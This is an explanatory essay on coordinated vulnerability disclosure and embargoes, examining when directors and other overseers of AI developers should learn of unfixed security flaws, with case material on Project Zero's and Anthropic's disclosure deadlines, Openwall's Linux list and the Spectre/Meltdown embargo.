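# Disclosure embargoes and AI security flaws: when boards and advisors should be told

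## How embargoes work, and who oversees AI developers

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it and agreeing when to make it public. People who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret until that date, a period called an embargo. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988 and describes the method in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The practice developed for ordinary software, and companies that build AI models have adopted it. It mostly doesn't address when the people who oversee a company, such as its directors, should learn of an unfixed flaw.

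OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this question over its own internal access rules. According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, some staff were raising security weaknesses even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One weakness was that anybody who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. Closing that gap takes time because it means changing how the whole engineering staff works. Until it is closed, each person who learns exactly where it lies could pass that information to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Directors cannot close the gap themselves, but they can ask why management has left it open and make management choose between closing it and shipping the next product.

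Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One person said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. The account relies on unnamed people, and it is better evidence that the board heard the warnings than of how it responded.

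### The path of a flaw

In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC describes six phases in handling a flaw. A finder discovers it, and a reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against its other work, then develops and tests a fix. Next, the parties publish an advisory, and the deployers, who run the product, install the fix. Publication comes before installation because most deployers learn about the fix from the advisory, so some remain exposed after the embargo ends.

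Some cases need a fifth party, a coordinator, because the vendor doesn't respond or disputes the report, or because the same flaw affects products from hundreds of companies. CERT/CC describes the coordinator as a relay between the other parties. Both CERT/CC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) do this work. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA catalogues incoming reports, removes duplicates and works through the risk with the vendor.

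CERT/CC cites research that neither publishing everything about a flaw at once nor never disclosing it serves society best. It distinguishes several practices between these extremes by how much the finder reveals and who sets the publication date. In a limited disclosure, the publisher says that a flaw exists but withholds the technical detail needed to reproduce or exploit it, to slow attackers down. Under so-called responsible disclosure, the reporter sets a timeline and expects the vendor to adapt. Under coordinated disclosure, the two negotiate a timeline, and if they fail to agree, the reporter may still publish everything.

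CERT/CC reduces the disclosure process to two questions that participants keep asking: "What actions should I take in response to this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. Usually, who needs to know depends on who needs to act. In *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, CERT/CC explains that the makers of a patch are told early because everyone downstream is waiting for them, while those who will only install it can be told later. This order has no obvious place for someone who has no action to take.

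The guide also lists principles: reduce harm, presume that a reporter means well, avoid surprise, prefer rewarding good behaviour to punishing bad, follow professional ethics, and learn from each case. CERT/CC adds that disclosure is a "wicked problem" with incomplete, changing requirements, so no formula settles it. Two of the principles conflict over whether to tell a board. CERT/CC recommends avoiding surprise because it sours tense negotiations, which is a reason to tell directors before they read about the flaw in a newspaper, but reducing harm is a reason to tell few people.

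### What an embargo asks of those inside it

CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines an embargo as an informal agreement among peers, unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract with penalties. Anyone may decline or leave an embargo, though others may then exclude them from later cases. An embargo should cover the smallest group that can deal with the flaw and last the shortest time needed, from a few days to a few months. It must have an exact end date, and participants may not use repeated extensions to delay publication indefinitely. Some finders, including Google's Project Zero team, set the date in advance and keep to it.

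Under CERT/CC's rules, at least, bringing a new person into an embargo does not count as releasing the information, provided that the person accepts the terms. A company can therefore brief a director who has agreed to keep the information confidential without breaking its agreement with the other participants.

But it has also added someone who could leak the flaw, and CERT/CC quantifies how this raises the risk. If each party independently has a chance *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a leak is about 1% for ten parties, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. The number of parties can be that large. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast range of software.

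In small groups, each extra person adds roughly *p* to the chance of a leak, so CERT/CC overstates the growth by calling it exponential. Suppose that twenty engineers know of a flaw and the company then tells eight directors. At CERT/CC's illustrative odds of 1 in 1,000 per person, the chance of a leak rises from about 2.0% to about 2.8%. But if each director has a 1 in 50 chance of letting something slip, because directors have other companies, assistants and unmanaged phones, the total is nearly 17%. CERT/CC admits that the real odds are hard to measure, so this calculation isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the habits of the people told matter more than a few extra people. CERT/CC also warns that wider audiences bring in people unused to handling such secrets.

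The risk also grows with time. CERT/CC considers a shorter embargo a more reliable protection than a shorter list of recipients. CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partner agencies say in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently. Security researchers call this rediscovery.

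### How far the information may travel

Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how far information may be shared. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the labels, and the current version dates from August 2022. The middle column below gives the limits from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the right-hand column gives CERT/CC's advice from *Operational Security*.

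| Label | Who may receive the information | CERT/CC's advice for disclosure cases |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | Usually too restrictive for an effective response |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Workable with a single vendor, or for early warnings to deployers |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | The usual choice before publication |
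| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels | Useful close to publication, with care |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | For flaws already public |

The source of the information chooses the label, and recipients must ask the source before sharing more widely than the label allows. CERT/CC cautions against TLP:RED because an analyst who receives a red report may be unable to show it to a manager, or even to the team that would write the fix. The analyst could not show it to a director either.

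For the other labels, the answer depends on who counts as part of the organisation. FIRST defines an organisation as people who share an affiliation through formal membership and are under common policies. Directors fit that definition reasonably well, but trustees, advisory council members and visiting evaluators fit it poorly. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) lets staff pass AMBER information up to a parent company only if they provide the parent's cybersecurity services, and requires the originator's permission for AMBER+STRICT. These rules could limit what overseers in a parent body can be told, for example at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation sits above the company.

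There are easy, legitimate ways around these limits. A source can attach a caveat to the label, and one of CISA's model caveats allows a recipient to inform its parent organisation. A developer that found the flaw itself is the source, so it can include its directors on the list from the start. TLP is not legally binding and does not override legal duties, so a company cannot cite a label as a reason to withhold what a law requires it to report. CISA advises listeners to treat spoken information as TLP:CLEAR when the speaker names no label, so directors briefed aloud without one may think they are free to share what they heard.

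### The people who oversee an AI developer

An overseer, here, is anyone charged with checking an AI developer from outside its management. Their powers differ a great deal.

- Directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and can order management to spend money on a repair or to hold back a product.
- A board safety committee is a smaller group of directors with a delegated task; OpenAI's, as the company described it in 2024, can delay the release of a model until its concerns are met.
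- Trustees usually act at one remove: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors but does not run the company.
- Advisors can recommend a course of action, and management can ignore them.
- Outside evaluators can test what the developer lets them see and report what their agreement lets them publish.
- Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can test models that developers submit by agreement and advise the ministers and regulators who hold the legal powers.

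Developers can give outside evaluators extensive access while still limiting what they see and publish. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and internal systems. Anthropic excluded some categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models), because it considered them at high risk of leaking. OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. An evaluator may therefore know more about a flaw than a director does but have no power to do more than document it, perhaps with redactions.

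### Jailbreaks, infrastructure weaknesses and breaches

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, and it is universal if it works across many kinds of forbidden request. The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding a filter that blocks certain exchanges, or watching accounts for signs of abuse. Most of these are mitigations, which reduce the harm without removing the flaw, so a reworded prompt may still succeed. CISA and its partners accept mitigating controls as a proper remedy for software. But a software team can usually test whether a patch has fixed a flaw, and an AI developer has no equally clear test for a jailbreak.

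CERT/CC observes in *Other Roles and Variations* that a cloud provider controls its own systems and can sometimes repair every machine within minutes of a code change. An AI developer that hosts its own model has the same advantage in speed because it is both vendor and deployer. A developer that has released a model for download lacks this advantage because it cannot recall the copies. Keeping a jailbreak secret withholds its wording or method from people who may be able to reuse it without any technical skill.

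Infrastructure weaknesses, such as an unpatched server, a badly guarded password or the broad access to code at OpenAI, are closer to what CERT/CC had in mind. Engineers can fix them with a patch, a changed setting or narrower permissions, then check whether the fix worked. Keeping a weakness secret protects whatever it exposes, which for an AI developer may include customer data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the weakness is in another company's software, the developer is only one of many deployers, and someone else may control the embargo and its labels.

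In a breach, an intruder has already gained access. Responding means removing the intruder, closing the route in, working out what they took and warning those affected, but none of this can undo a theft. The case for secrecy is also much weaker, because at least one adversary knows the way in. CERT/CC's rules in *Negotiating Embargoes* forbid a new embargo once the flaw, or a working exploit for it, is public, and CERT/CC treats evidence of active exploitation as a strong reason to disclose sooner. Secrecy can still protect the investigation and the company's reputation, but reputation is no reason to keep directors uninformed.

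An investigation can be a serious reason to limit who is told. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, and US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with installing it. While an insider is under suspicion, telling many people may alert him. This is a reason to choose carefully which overseers to tell, and to tell them in person, but it does not justify keeping the matter from all of them.

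### Those who repair and those who judge

Embargo lists include people who can help repair a flaw, whereas overseers need the information to judge the people repairing it. CERT/CC's need-to-know principle covers those who must have the information to do their job, so a director, whose job is oversight, seems to qualify. But CERT/CC also recommends sharing with the fewest people who can coordinate and remedy the flaw, which excludes directors.

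Some participants go further and refuse to notify anyone who cannot contribute directly to a fix. In *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, CERT/CC accepts this for simple cases but objects when a flaw crosses industries, when it affects critical infrastructure or national security, or when the people who best understand its consequences work elsewhere. CERT/CC has seen regulators take part in embargoes, but it warns that a participant legally required to report flaws to a government may not be able to keep the terms. It also advises treating known leakers like parties with very short embargoes, which can mean telling them late or only at publication. All of these reasons concern the flaw and its effects, and none is the need for someone to check whether the vendor is handling it properly.

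Software embargoes have managed without overseers because the person who found the flaw often checks that the vendor fixes it. A researcher who reported a flaw has a strong incentive to track the deadline, and can publish if the vendor stalls. When an AI developer's own staff find the flaw, no outsider can threaten to publish, and management decides both how long the repair should take and who learns that it is overdue. This seems the best argument for telling overseers about embargoed flaws, and it is strongest for flaws that outsiders have not found. In the closest official guidance, CISA and its partners want senior leadership formally notified of recurring classes of flaw, with figures and trends, but that would not alert a board to a particular flaw that is still unrepaired.

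A company can try to satisfy both needs with limited notice, telling an overseer that a flaw exists, how serious it is and when it should be fixed, but not how to exploit it. CERT/CC notes that knowing which component has a flaw can be enough for a determined person to find it, so a careful notice would also leave out the component. A director could still tell from such a notice that a repair was three weeks late, but would find it harder to tell whether management had rated the flaw honestly, because the rating also comes from management. Checking the rating takes someone who has seen the technical details and does not answer to the people who wrote the notice.

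## Fixed disclosure deadlines: Google's Project Zero and Anthropic

Without a deadline, the company whose product has a flaw decides how long the flaw stays secret. It loses little by waiting, because the people at risk are its customers, who don't know about the flaw. A finder who commits in advance to publishing on a fixed date takes that decision away from the company.

Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014, looks for security flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. Its researchers adopted disclosure deadlines after letting vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, according to the team's policy FAQ (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). Under the earlier approach, many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Under deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.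 The team names neither vendor, and both may have had other reasons to improve, so its overall record is stronger evidence. By July 2025, it had handled 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published only 95 before a patch reached users.

So the threat to publish is the main pressure on vendors to fix flaws, and it works only if they believe it. Project Zero had extended a deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which vendors got 216 days. It holds Google's own products to the same rule. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details, so a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by dismissing the report.

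### From 90 days to 30

The rule caused a public dispute almost immediately. On 11 January 2015, Google published a flaw in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft planned to patch it. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). A month later, Google (2015) added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. It defended its 90-day deadline as a middle ground between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers.

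By 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported on time, but the team had begun to worry about the quality of the fixes. Willis (2020) described vendors who patched the symptom without fixing the underlying cause, so that attackers could revive an old exploit with minor changes. Under the new rules Willis announced, the team published a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, even if the vendor fixed it on day 20. A vendor that patched early would have more time to get the patch installed before the details came out.

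Vendors did not speed up much, and they kept objecting that details appeared before most users had installed the patch. Willis (2021) therefore announced "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users 30 days after the fix to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. A flaw not patched by day 90 became public that day, unless the grace period applied. Vendors had 7 days instead of 90 to fix flaws that attackers were already using. Willis expected to move to 84 and 28 days in 2022 and to keep shortening both periods, but in July 2025 the deadline was still 90 days.

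Project Zero then announced a much sharper change, on 13 November 2026 by Infosecurity Magazine's dating. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives the fullest account. The team now publishes technical details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new policy removes both the extra month for installation and the grace period. If a vendor patches a product on day 83, users now have a week to install the fix before the details come out, down from 30 days.

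Project Zero's reasons all concern large language models, which help attackers find flaws and make it more likely that several parties find the same flaw during an embargo. Models also shorten the path from a published patch to a working attack, so the team now assumes that there is no delay and that a month's silence after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. The assumption looks rough but not absurd. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, did this with patches for React, a popular web framework. Finally, the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

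A few exceptions remain. Google's general policy, with its 7-day limit, still applies to flaws under active attack. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already revealed the details or the vendor asks it to. Hardware flaws may still get more time, as Spectre and Meltdown did.

The vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports had warned that an immediate switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also predicted that a harsh deadline would pull engineers away from worse flaws to work on Project Zero's reports, and that some vendors would stop trying. Project Zero staged the timetable to address the concern about an immediate switch. This does less to address the concern about priorities, since a 30-day deadline distorts which flaws engineers fix first as much in 2028 as in 2026.

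Project Zero's records suggest that many vendors will struggle to meet a 30-day deadline. By 3 November, vendors had closed 57 of the reports on Project Zero's list for 2026: 19 within 30 days, 17 in 31 to 60 days, and 21 in more than 60. At that pace, the 2028 rule would have made two-thirds of these flaws public before they were fixed. But the vendors were working to a 90-day deadline, and some would presumably have moved faster under a shorter one.

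The slow cases came mostly from large companies such as Samsung, Apple and Adobe. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted software maintainers would burn out and give up, and that Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw it sent them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. The list is consistent with Silvanovich's reply, since Linux kernel developers and the FreeType font project closed their nine reports in 0 to 31 days. But those are only nine reports, and Hutchins was worried about the reports from all finders combined.

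### The chance that someone else finds it

The argument for shorter deadlines depends heavily on how likely others are to rediscover the flaw. The simplest model assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, λ finds per day. The chance that at least one other party has found the flaw after *T* days is then 1 − e^(−λ*T*).

Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, estimated in 2017 that outsiders had found about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) after a year, CyberScoop reported. That implies a λ of about 0.00016 a day. The Decoder described a very different case from 2026. In April, Anand reported that an online store let anyone complete a purchase without paying, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If the six weeks began with the first report, ten more came in 42 days, which gives a λ of about 0.24 a day, roughly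 1,500 times RAND's figure.

The table applies the formula to both rates and to one in between. The results are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2017 estimate (λ ≈ 0.00016) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Someone else finds the flaw after 55 days on average (λ ≈ 0.018) | 12% | 42% | 81% |
| The flaw with eleven reporters (λ ≈ 0.24) | 81% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

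Neither extreme is a good guide to the typical flaw. RAND's researchers put rediscovery after 90 days at 0.87%, not the 1.4% that a constant rate implies, so the formula doesn't fit even their own data well. The blogger hboeck objected that nobody could calculate such a rate without knowing every zero-day that others had found. The store flaw is misleading in the other direction, because Anand picked it for being striking. The vendor's staff also told him that near-identical reports arrive in waves once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, whereas the formula treats each find as independent. The count of eleven includes only people who reported the flaw, and nobody knows how many others found it and kept quiet.

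*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimates a higher rediscovery rate than RAND did, at 12.7% across its data, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, so assuming a constant rate understates the risk in the first weeks and overstates it later. Newer evidence is less complete but suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common. *Expanding Transparency*, from Google, reports that duplicate submissions to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its products, are at 15 times the 2023 level, though some of that growth must come from an increase in reports of every kind. In spring 2026, other finders broke a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw within hours.

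The middle row of the table uses the rediscovery rate at which cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 makes the most difference, lowering the chance of rediscovery from 81% to 42%. At RAND's rate, the cut lowers the chance by about one percentage point. For the store flaw it makes practically no difference, because somebody else has almost certainly found the flaw long before day 30. Ozment (2005) suggested that the likelihood of rediscovery should help to set the length of disclosure windows, and on these numbers no single window suits every flaw.

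The gain also depends on the vendor producing a fix by the earlier date. If it doesn't, publication tells every attacker about a flaw that only some of them might have found. Project Zero argues that attackers capable of using one of its reports could usually find an equivalent flaw anyway, since a typical report covers only one step of a full attack. That argument was reasonable when turning a report into an attack took scarce skill, but the team's own account of what models can do has since weakened it.

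### Anthropic's deadlines and OpenAI's open-ended policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shortened its deadlines three days after Project Zero did, similarly reasoning that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it is authorised to examine. The new default is 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws, 45 days for the rest and 7 days for flaws under active attack. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. These terms apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and until then its limit is 90 days.

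Anthropic's deadlines are more flexible than Project Zero's. A maintainer (the person or group responsible for a piece of software) who is making progress can get 14 more days, or 7 more for a flaw under attack. Anthropic can also adjust any deadline in extenuating circumstances. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days. Project Zero ignores severity because, it argues, severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Severity does affect how much damage they can do, which is a good reason to fix the worst flaws first but a weaker reason to keep milder flaws secret longer.

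Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it reports. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), it had told maintainers of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. In May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, about one in sixteen. The ratio doesn't measure neglect, because patches always trail reports, and 3,225 of the reports in the November count went to maintainers without outside checking and may include false alarms. But The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* noted in May that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, although a serious flaw took only two weeks to fix on average. If so, flaws wait much longer than they take to repair, and a 30-day deadline doesn't shorten the queue unless someone adds engineers.

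Anthropic also has a backlog of confirmed flaws that no deadline covers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings by November, but the company had passed on only 1,862 findings by that route. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported for lack of capacity. Its deadlines start when it sends a report, so until then it can delay as vendors could before deadlines were introduced. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger of 7,349 entries. Each entry is a hash, a code computed from a finding's details that cannot practically be reversed to reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can check that it matches the earlier code. VulnCheck, a security company, criticised Anthropic for not updating the ledger in its first three weeks. It also found entries for flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them, which may mean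 that someone else had found them first.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same expectation about AI. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025), it left timelines open-ended because it expected models to find more bugs, of greater complexity, which maintainers might need longer to fix properly. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, in the version dated 22 September 2025, keeps that default: "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." The wording was unchanged in July 2026, four months before Google and Anthropic announced their cuts.

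OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it, for example if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. Its threat to publish therefore depends on a judgement about the vendor's conduct. That gives the vendor much more room to argue than a fixed deadline would, because it will usually have an explanation for the delay.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

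Since July 2025 Project Zero has also tried announcing flaws long before revealing what they are. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the affected product, the report date and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explained that the team wanted to help companies that build on someone else's software. A phone maker may depend on a chip supplier's driver and not know that a fix is coming.

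Project Zero preferred a public notice to telling affected companies in confidence. It has long declined requests to share its reports with affected third parties, because in its experience embargoed sharing led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. With a public notice, no one has to choose recipients, but attackers can see it too.

Willis responded to that worry by calling the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", since it contains no technical detail. This seems right for a product as large as an operating system, because everyone already assumes that it has undiscovered flaws. The answer is weaker for a small open-source project whose code changes are public. A commenter in the online thread *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure* (2025) pointed out that such a project may make only a handful of changes in 90 days that could bear on security.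 Someone who knows from the notice that a fix is coming can watch for it, pick out the relevant change and start building an exploit before users update.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, also objected that the notices don't give severity, so they could cause needless alarm, and that Google gains when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. The list includes Google's own Pixel phones and Android, which weakens the second objection. The trial has so far produced little information on another of its aims, tracking how long a fix takes to reach a user's device. For 46 of the 57 closed reports on the November list, Project Zero lists the date when the first user device received protection as unknown.

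### When the developer finds its own flaw

All these arrangements rely on a finder who can publish over the owner's objection, and an AI developer faces no such finder when its own staff discover the flaw. Anthropic's and OpenAI's outbound policies don't cover these flaws, because those policies concern other people's software. A report from outside doesn't necessarily set a deadline either. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers how the company numbers and handles flaws in its own products, asks finders not to publicise a flaw while the company works on a fix. Google will automatically publish bug bounty reports that it receives after 1 December 2026 and rewards with $10,000 or more, but not until 30 days after the fix, so it won't automatically publish a report of a flaw it never fixes.

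Project Zero comes closest to being an exception, because it is a team inside a company that is allowed to publicize its employer's unfixed flaws. On 3 November 2026 its list showed six flaws whose deadlines had passed without a fix, and five of them were in Pixel phones or Android. Google had known about the two oldest for 231 days. An internal team can evidently apply public deadlines to its own company, but the deadlines did not get these flaws fixed. Someone with authority over the engineers still had to decide that the flaws mattered.

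An AI developer would have good reason not to copy Project Zero's rule exactly. Project Zero can argue that a published report is only one piece of an attack, but a published jailbreak may be a complete attack. If the weakness is in the developer's own servers, no other company needs the details to install a patch. Willis conceded that when only the vendor can fix a flaw, even the early notices may bring it unwelcome attention.

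The fixed deadline is still worth keeping, but with a different consequence. When it passes, the developer could be required to notify its directors, leaving managers no discretion. The period would start when staff confirm the flaw and, as under Project Zero's new rule, would run whether or not management considers the flaw fixed. Project Zero stopped relying on that judgement because it was arguing with vendors over what counted as a fix, which is even harder to judge for jailbreaks.

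Directors could also get an early entry for each serious flaw, modelled on Project Zero's notices. It would give the date found, the date due and, to meet Schneier's objection, the severity, but not the affected component. A hash of the technical file would let directors check later that nobody had rewritten the file. They would need to receive the hash on the day of the entry, because Anthropic's ledger takes its commitment dates from the company's own records.

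The chance of rediscovery also affects how much detail directors should get. By CERT/CC's leak formula, briefing eight directors could add 0.8 to 15 percentage points to the risk of a leak, depending on how careful they are. At the middle rate in the table, the chance that an outsider finds the flaw within 30 days is 42%, larger than either figure. Many jailbreaks probably have that rate or a higher one, since anybody with an account can look for them, so keeping directors uninformed protects little. At RAND's rate the chance is 0.5%, and briefing directors is the larger risk. That rate may apply to weaknesses that only staff could discover, and for those it is safer to send the short entry, without the technical detail.

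## Who is told before the fix: Spectre, Linux and Project Glasswing

A disclosure deadline sets when a flaw becomes public. Until then, somebody has to choose who hears about it, usually by keeping a need-to-know list of those who must act on it. Most of these lists operate privately, but the list for Linux distributions (organisations such as Gentoo that package the Linux operating system for users) has public rules.

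### The rules of a need-to-know list

Openwall, a security project, runs this list and sets out the terms in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. A distribution qualifies only if early warning would help its users. It needs users outside its own organisation and a public record, going back at least a year, of releasing security fixes within ten days of a flaw's publication, since a distribution that takes months to release fixes gains little from a week's notice. A distribution that only rebuilds another's software must show that early notice would let it release fixes sooner. A current member or a long-standing participant in Openwall's public mailing list must vouch for the applicant, and participants in the public list discuss each application.

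Members may use what they learn to fix the flaw for their users. In rare extreme cases they may also protect the distribution's most essential servers, with changes that reveal as little as possible. Within the team, only people needed for that work may be told, and each must first accept the same terms. Until the embargo ends, members may not tell the rest of their organisation or their customers, or ship a fix, even without explaining it. Openwall describes this as TLP:AMBER with extra limits.

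Directors have no part in the repair, so a company that maintains a distribution can't tell its own directors about an embargoed flaw unless whoever reported it explicitly approves. The restriction also covers accidental sharing. Solar Designer (2017), the security specialist who runs the list, confirmed in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* that a member would break the policy by recording an embargoed flaw in a bug tracker open to all its staff.

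Under Openwall's policy, a member that leaks must tell the reporter and the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information went and what will prevent another leak. The policy has no procedure for expelling a leaker, though other participants can leave that member out of later cases, as CERT/CC advises. The arrangement depends on members reporting their own leaks, so it should work when an engineer forwards an email to the wrong address, but much less well when somebody sells the information.

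The time limit does more to contain the risk. Openwall allows embargoes of at most 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. When the embargo ends, the reporter must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw, and Openwall may publish the list's messages. It also publishes a table of when each flaw reached the private list and when it became public, so outsiders can check whether members kept to the terms.

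Openwall recorded 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. Reports from January to July rose to 91, from 44 in the same months of 2025 by Openwall's earlier count, while the median barely changed. Some embargoes far exceeded the limit. A Linux flaw due for publication on 31 March 2026 was not published until 7 May, almost 50 days after it was reported to the list.

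The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that most projects don't need a list of people to warn before publication. It recommends one when other companies run a project as a service or depend on it for critical infrastructure. It suggests warning them between one and 30 working days before publication, with a description of the flaw, the affected versions, the publication date, and how the patch will arrive. OpenSSF says early notice is not for avoiding bad publicity or favouring prominent users. Openwall similarly reads the "reputation" risk in the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) definitions as a risk to users, not to the member's own organisation, so neither would accept embarrassment to management as a reason for secrecy.

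### Spectre and Meltdown

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown covered a much larger repair, and lawmakers later asked the participants how they had set it up. The two flaws let a malicious program read sensitive data from a computer's memory. Researchers discovered them independently, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Project Zero told the processor companies Intel, AMD and ARM in June 2017 and initially gave them 90 days, MacRumors (2018) reported. The group later settled on 9 January 2018 for publication, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

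Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose operating systems and cloud services needed changes, also took part. Intel also told a few customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by MacSurfer. The secret came out about a week early. CyberScoop traces this to a tweet that drew wider scrutiny and forced the companies to publish in a hurry.

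Intel did not tell US-CERT, the government team that issued computer security warnings, about the flaws until 3 January, six months after learning of them and after online reports had begun to circulate. Intel said it saw no need to inform US authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws (iTnews, *Intel kept US infosec officials in the dark about chip flaws*). Current and former officials objected that the flaws potentially affected national security (Global News, *Intel hid security flaws from U.S. officials until they were leaked*).

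Intel's defence rests on need-to-know. Lenovo sells computers and Alibaba runs a cloud service, so both had machines to patch, whereas US-CERT had no processor code to repair. The weakness is that the defence relies on there having been no attacks so far. An embargo can fail on any day, and US-CERT would then have to advise people about flaws it had never heard of. Intel's choices also meant that the Chinese government could have heard about the flaws before the US government did, through companies under Chinese jurisdiction.

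On 24 January the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of all seven companies. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Raise Questions About Disclosure of CPU Flaws* reported that they asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the companies had notified US-CERT and CERT/CC, and how the secrecy had affected critical infrastructure. They also asked why health care organisations, manufacturers and energy companies had not been included. These organisations could not have rewritten an operating system, but they would have to install the patches and deal with any problems the patches caused.

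The lawmakers accepted that early disclosure could help attackers, as The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws* shows. But their letter questioned embargoes "regarding cybersecurity vulnerabilities in general", on the ground that no company or sector could protect its users alone. Senate Commerce chair John Thune and House Energy and Commerce chair Greg Walden later raised disclosure practice with CERT/CC. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* also records a concern that imprecise language could give companies and users a false sense of security.

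The same embargo also raised concerns about insider trading. In November 2017, about five months after Project Zero's report, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold all the shares he could while keeping the minimum Intel required him to hold. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a prearranged trading plan, but Krzanich had adopted that plan in October, when Intel already knew about the flaws.

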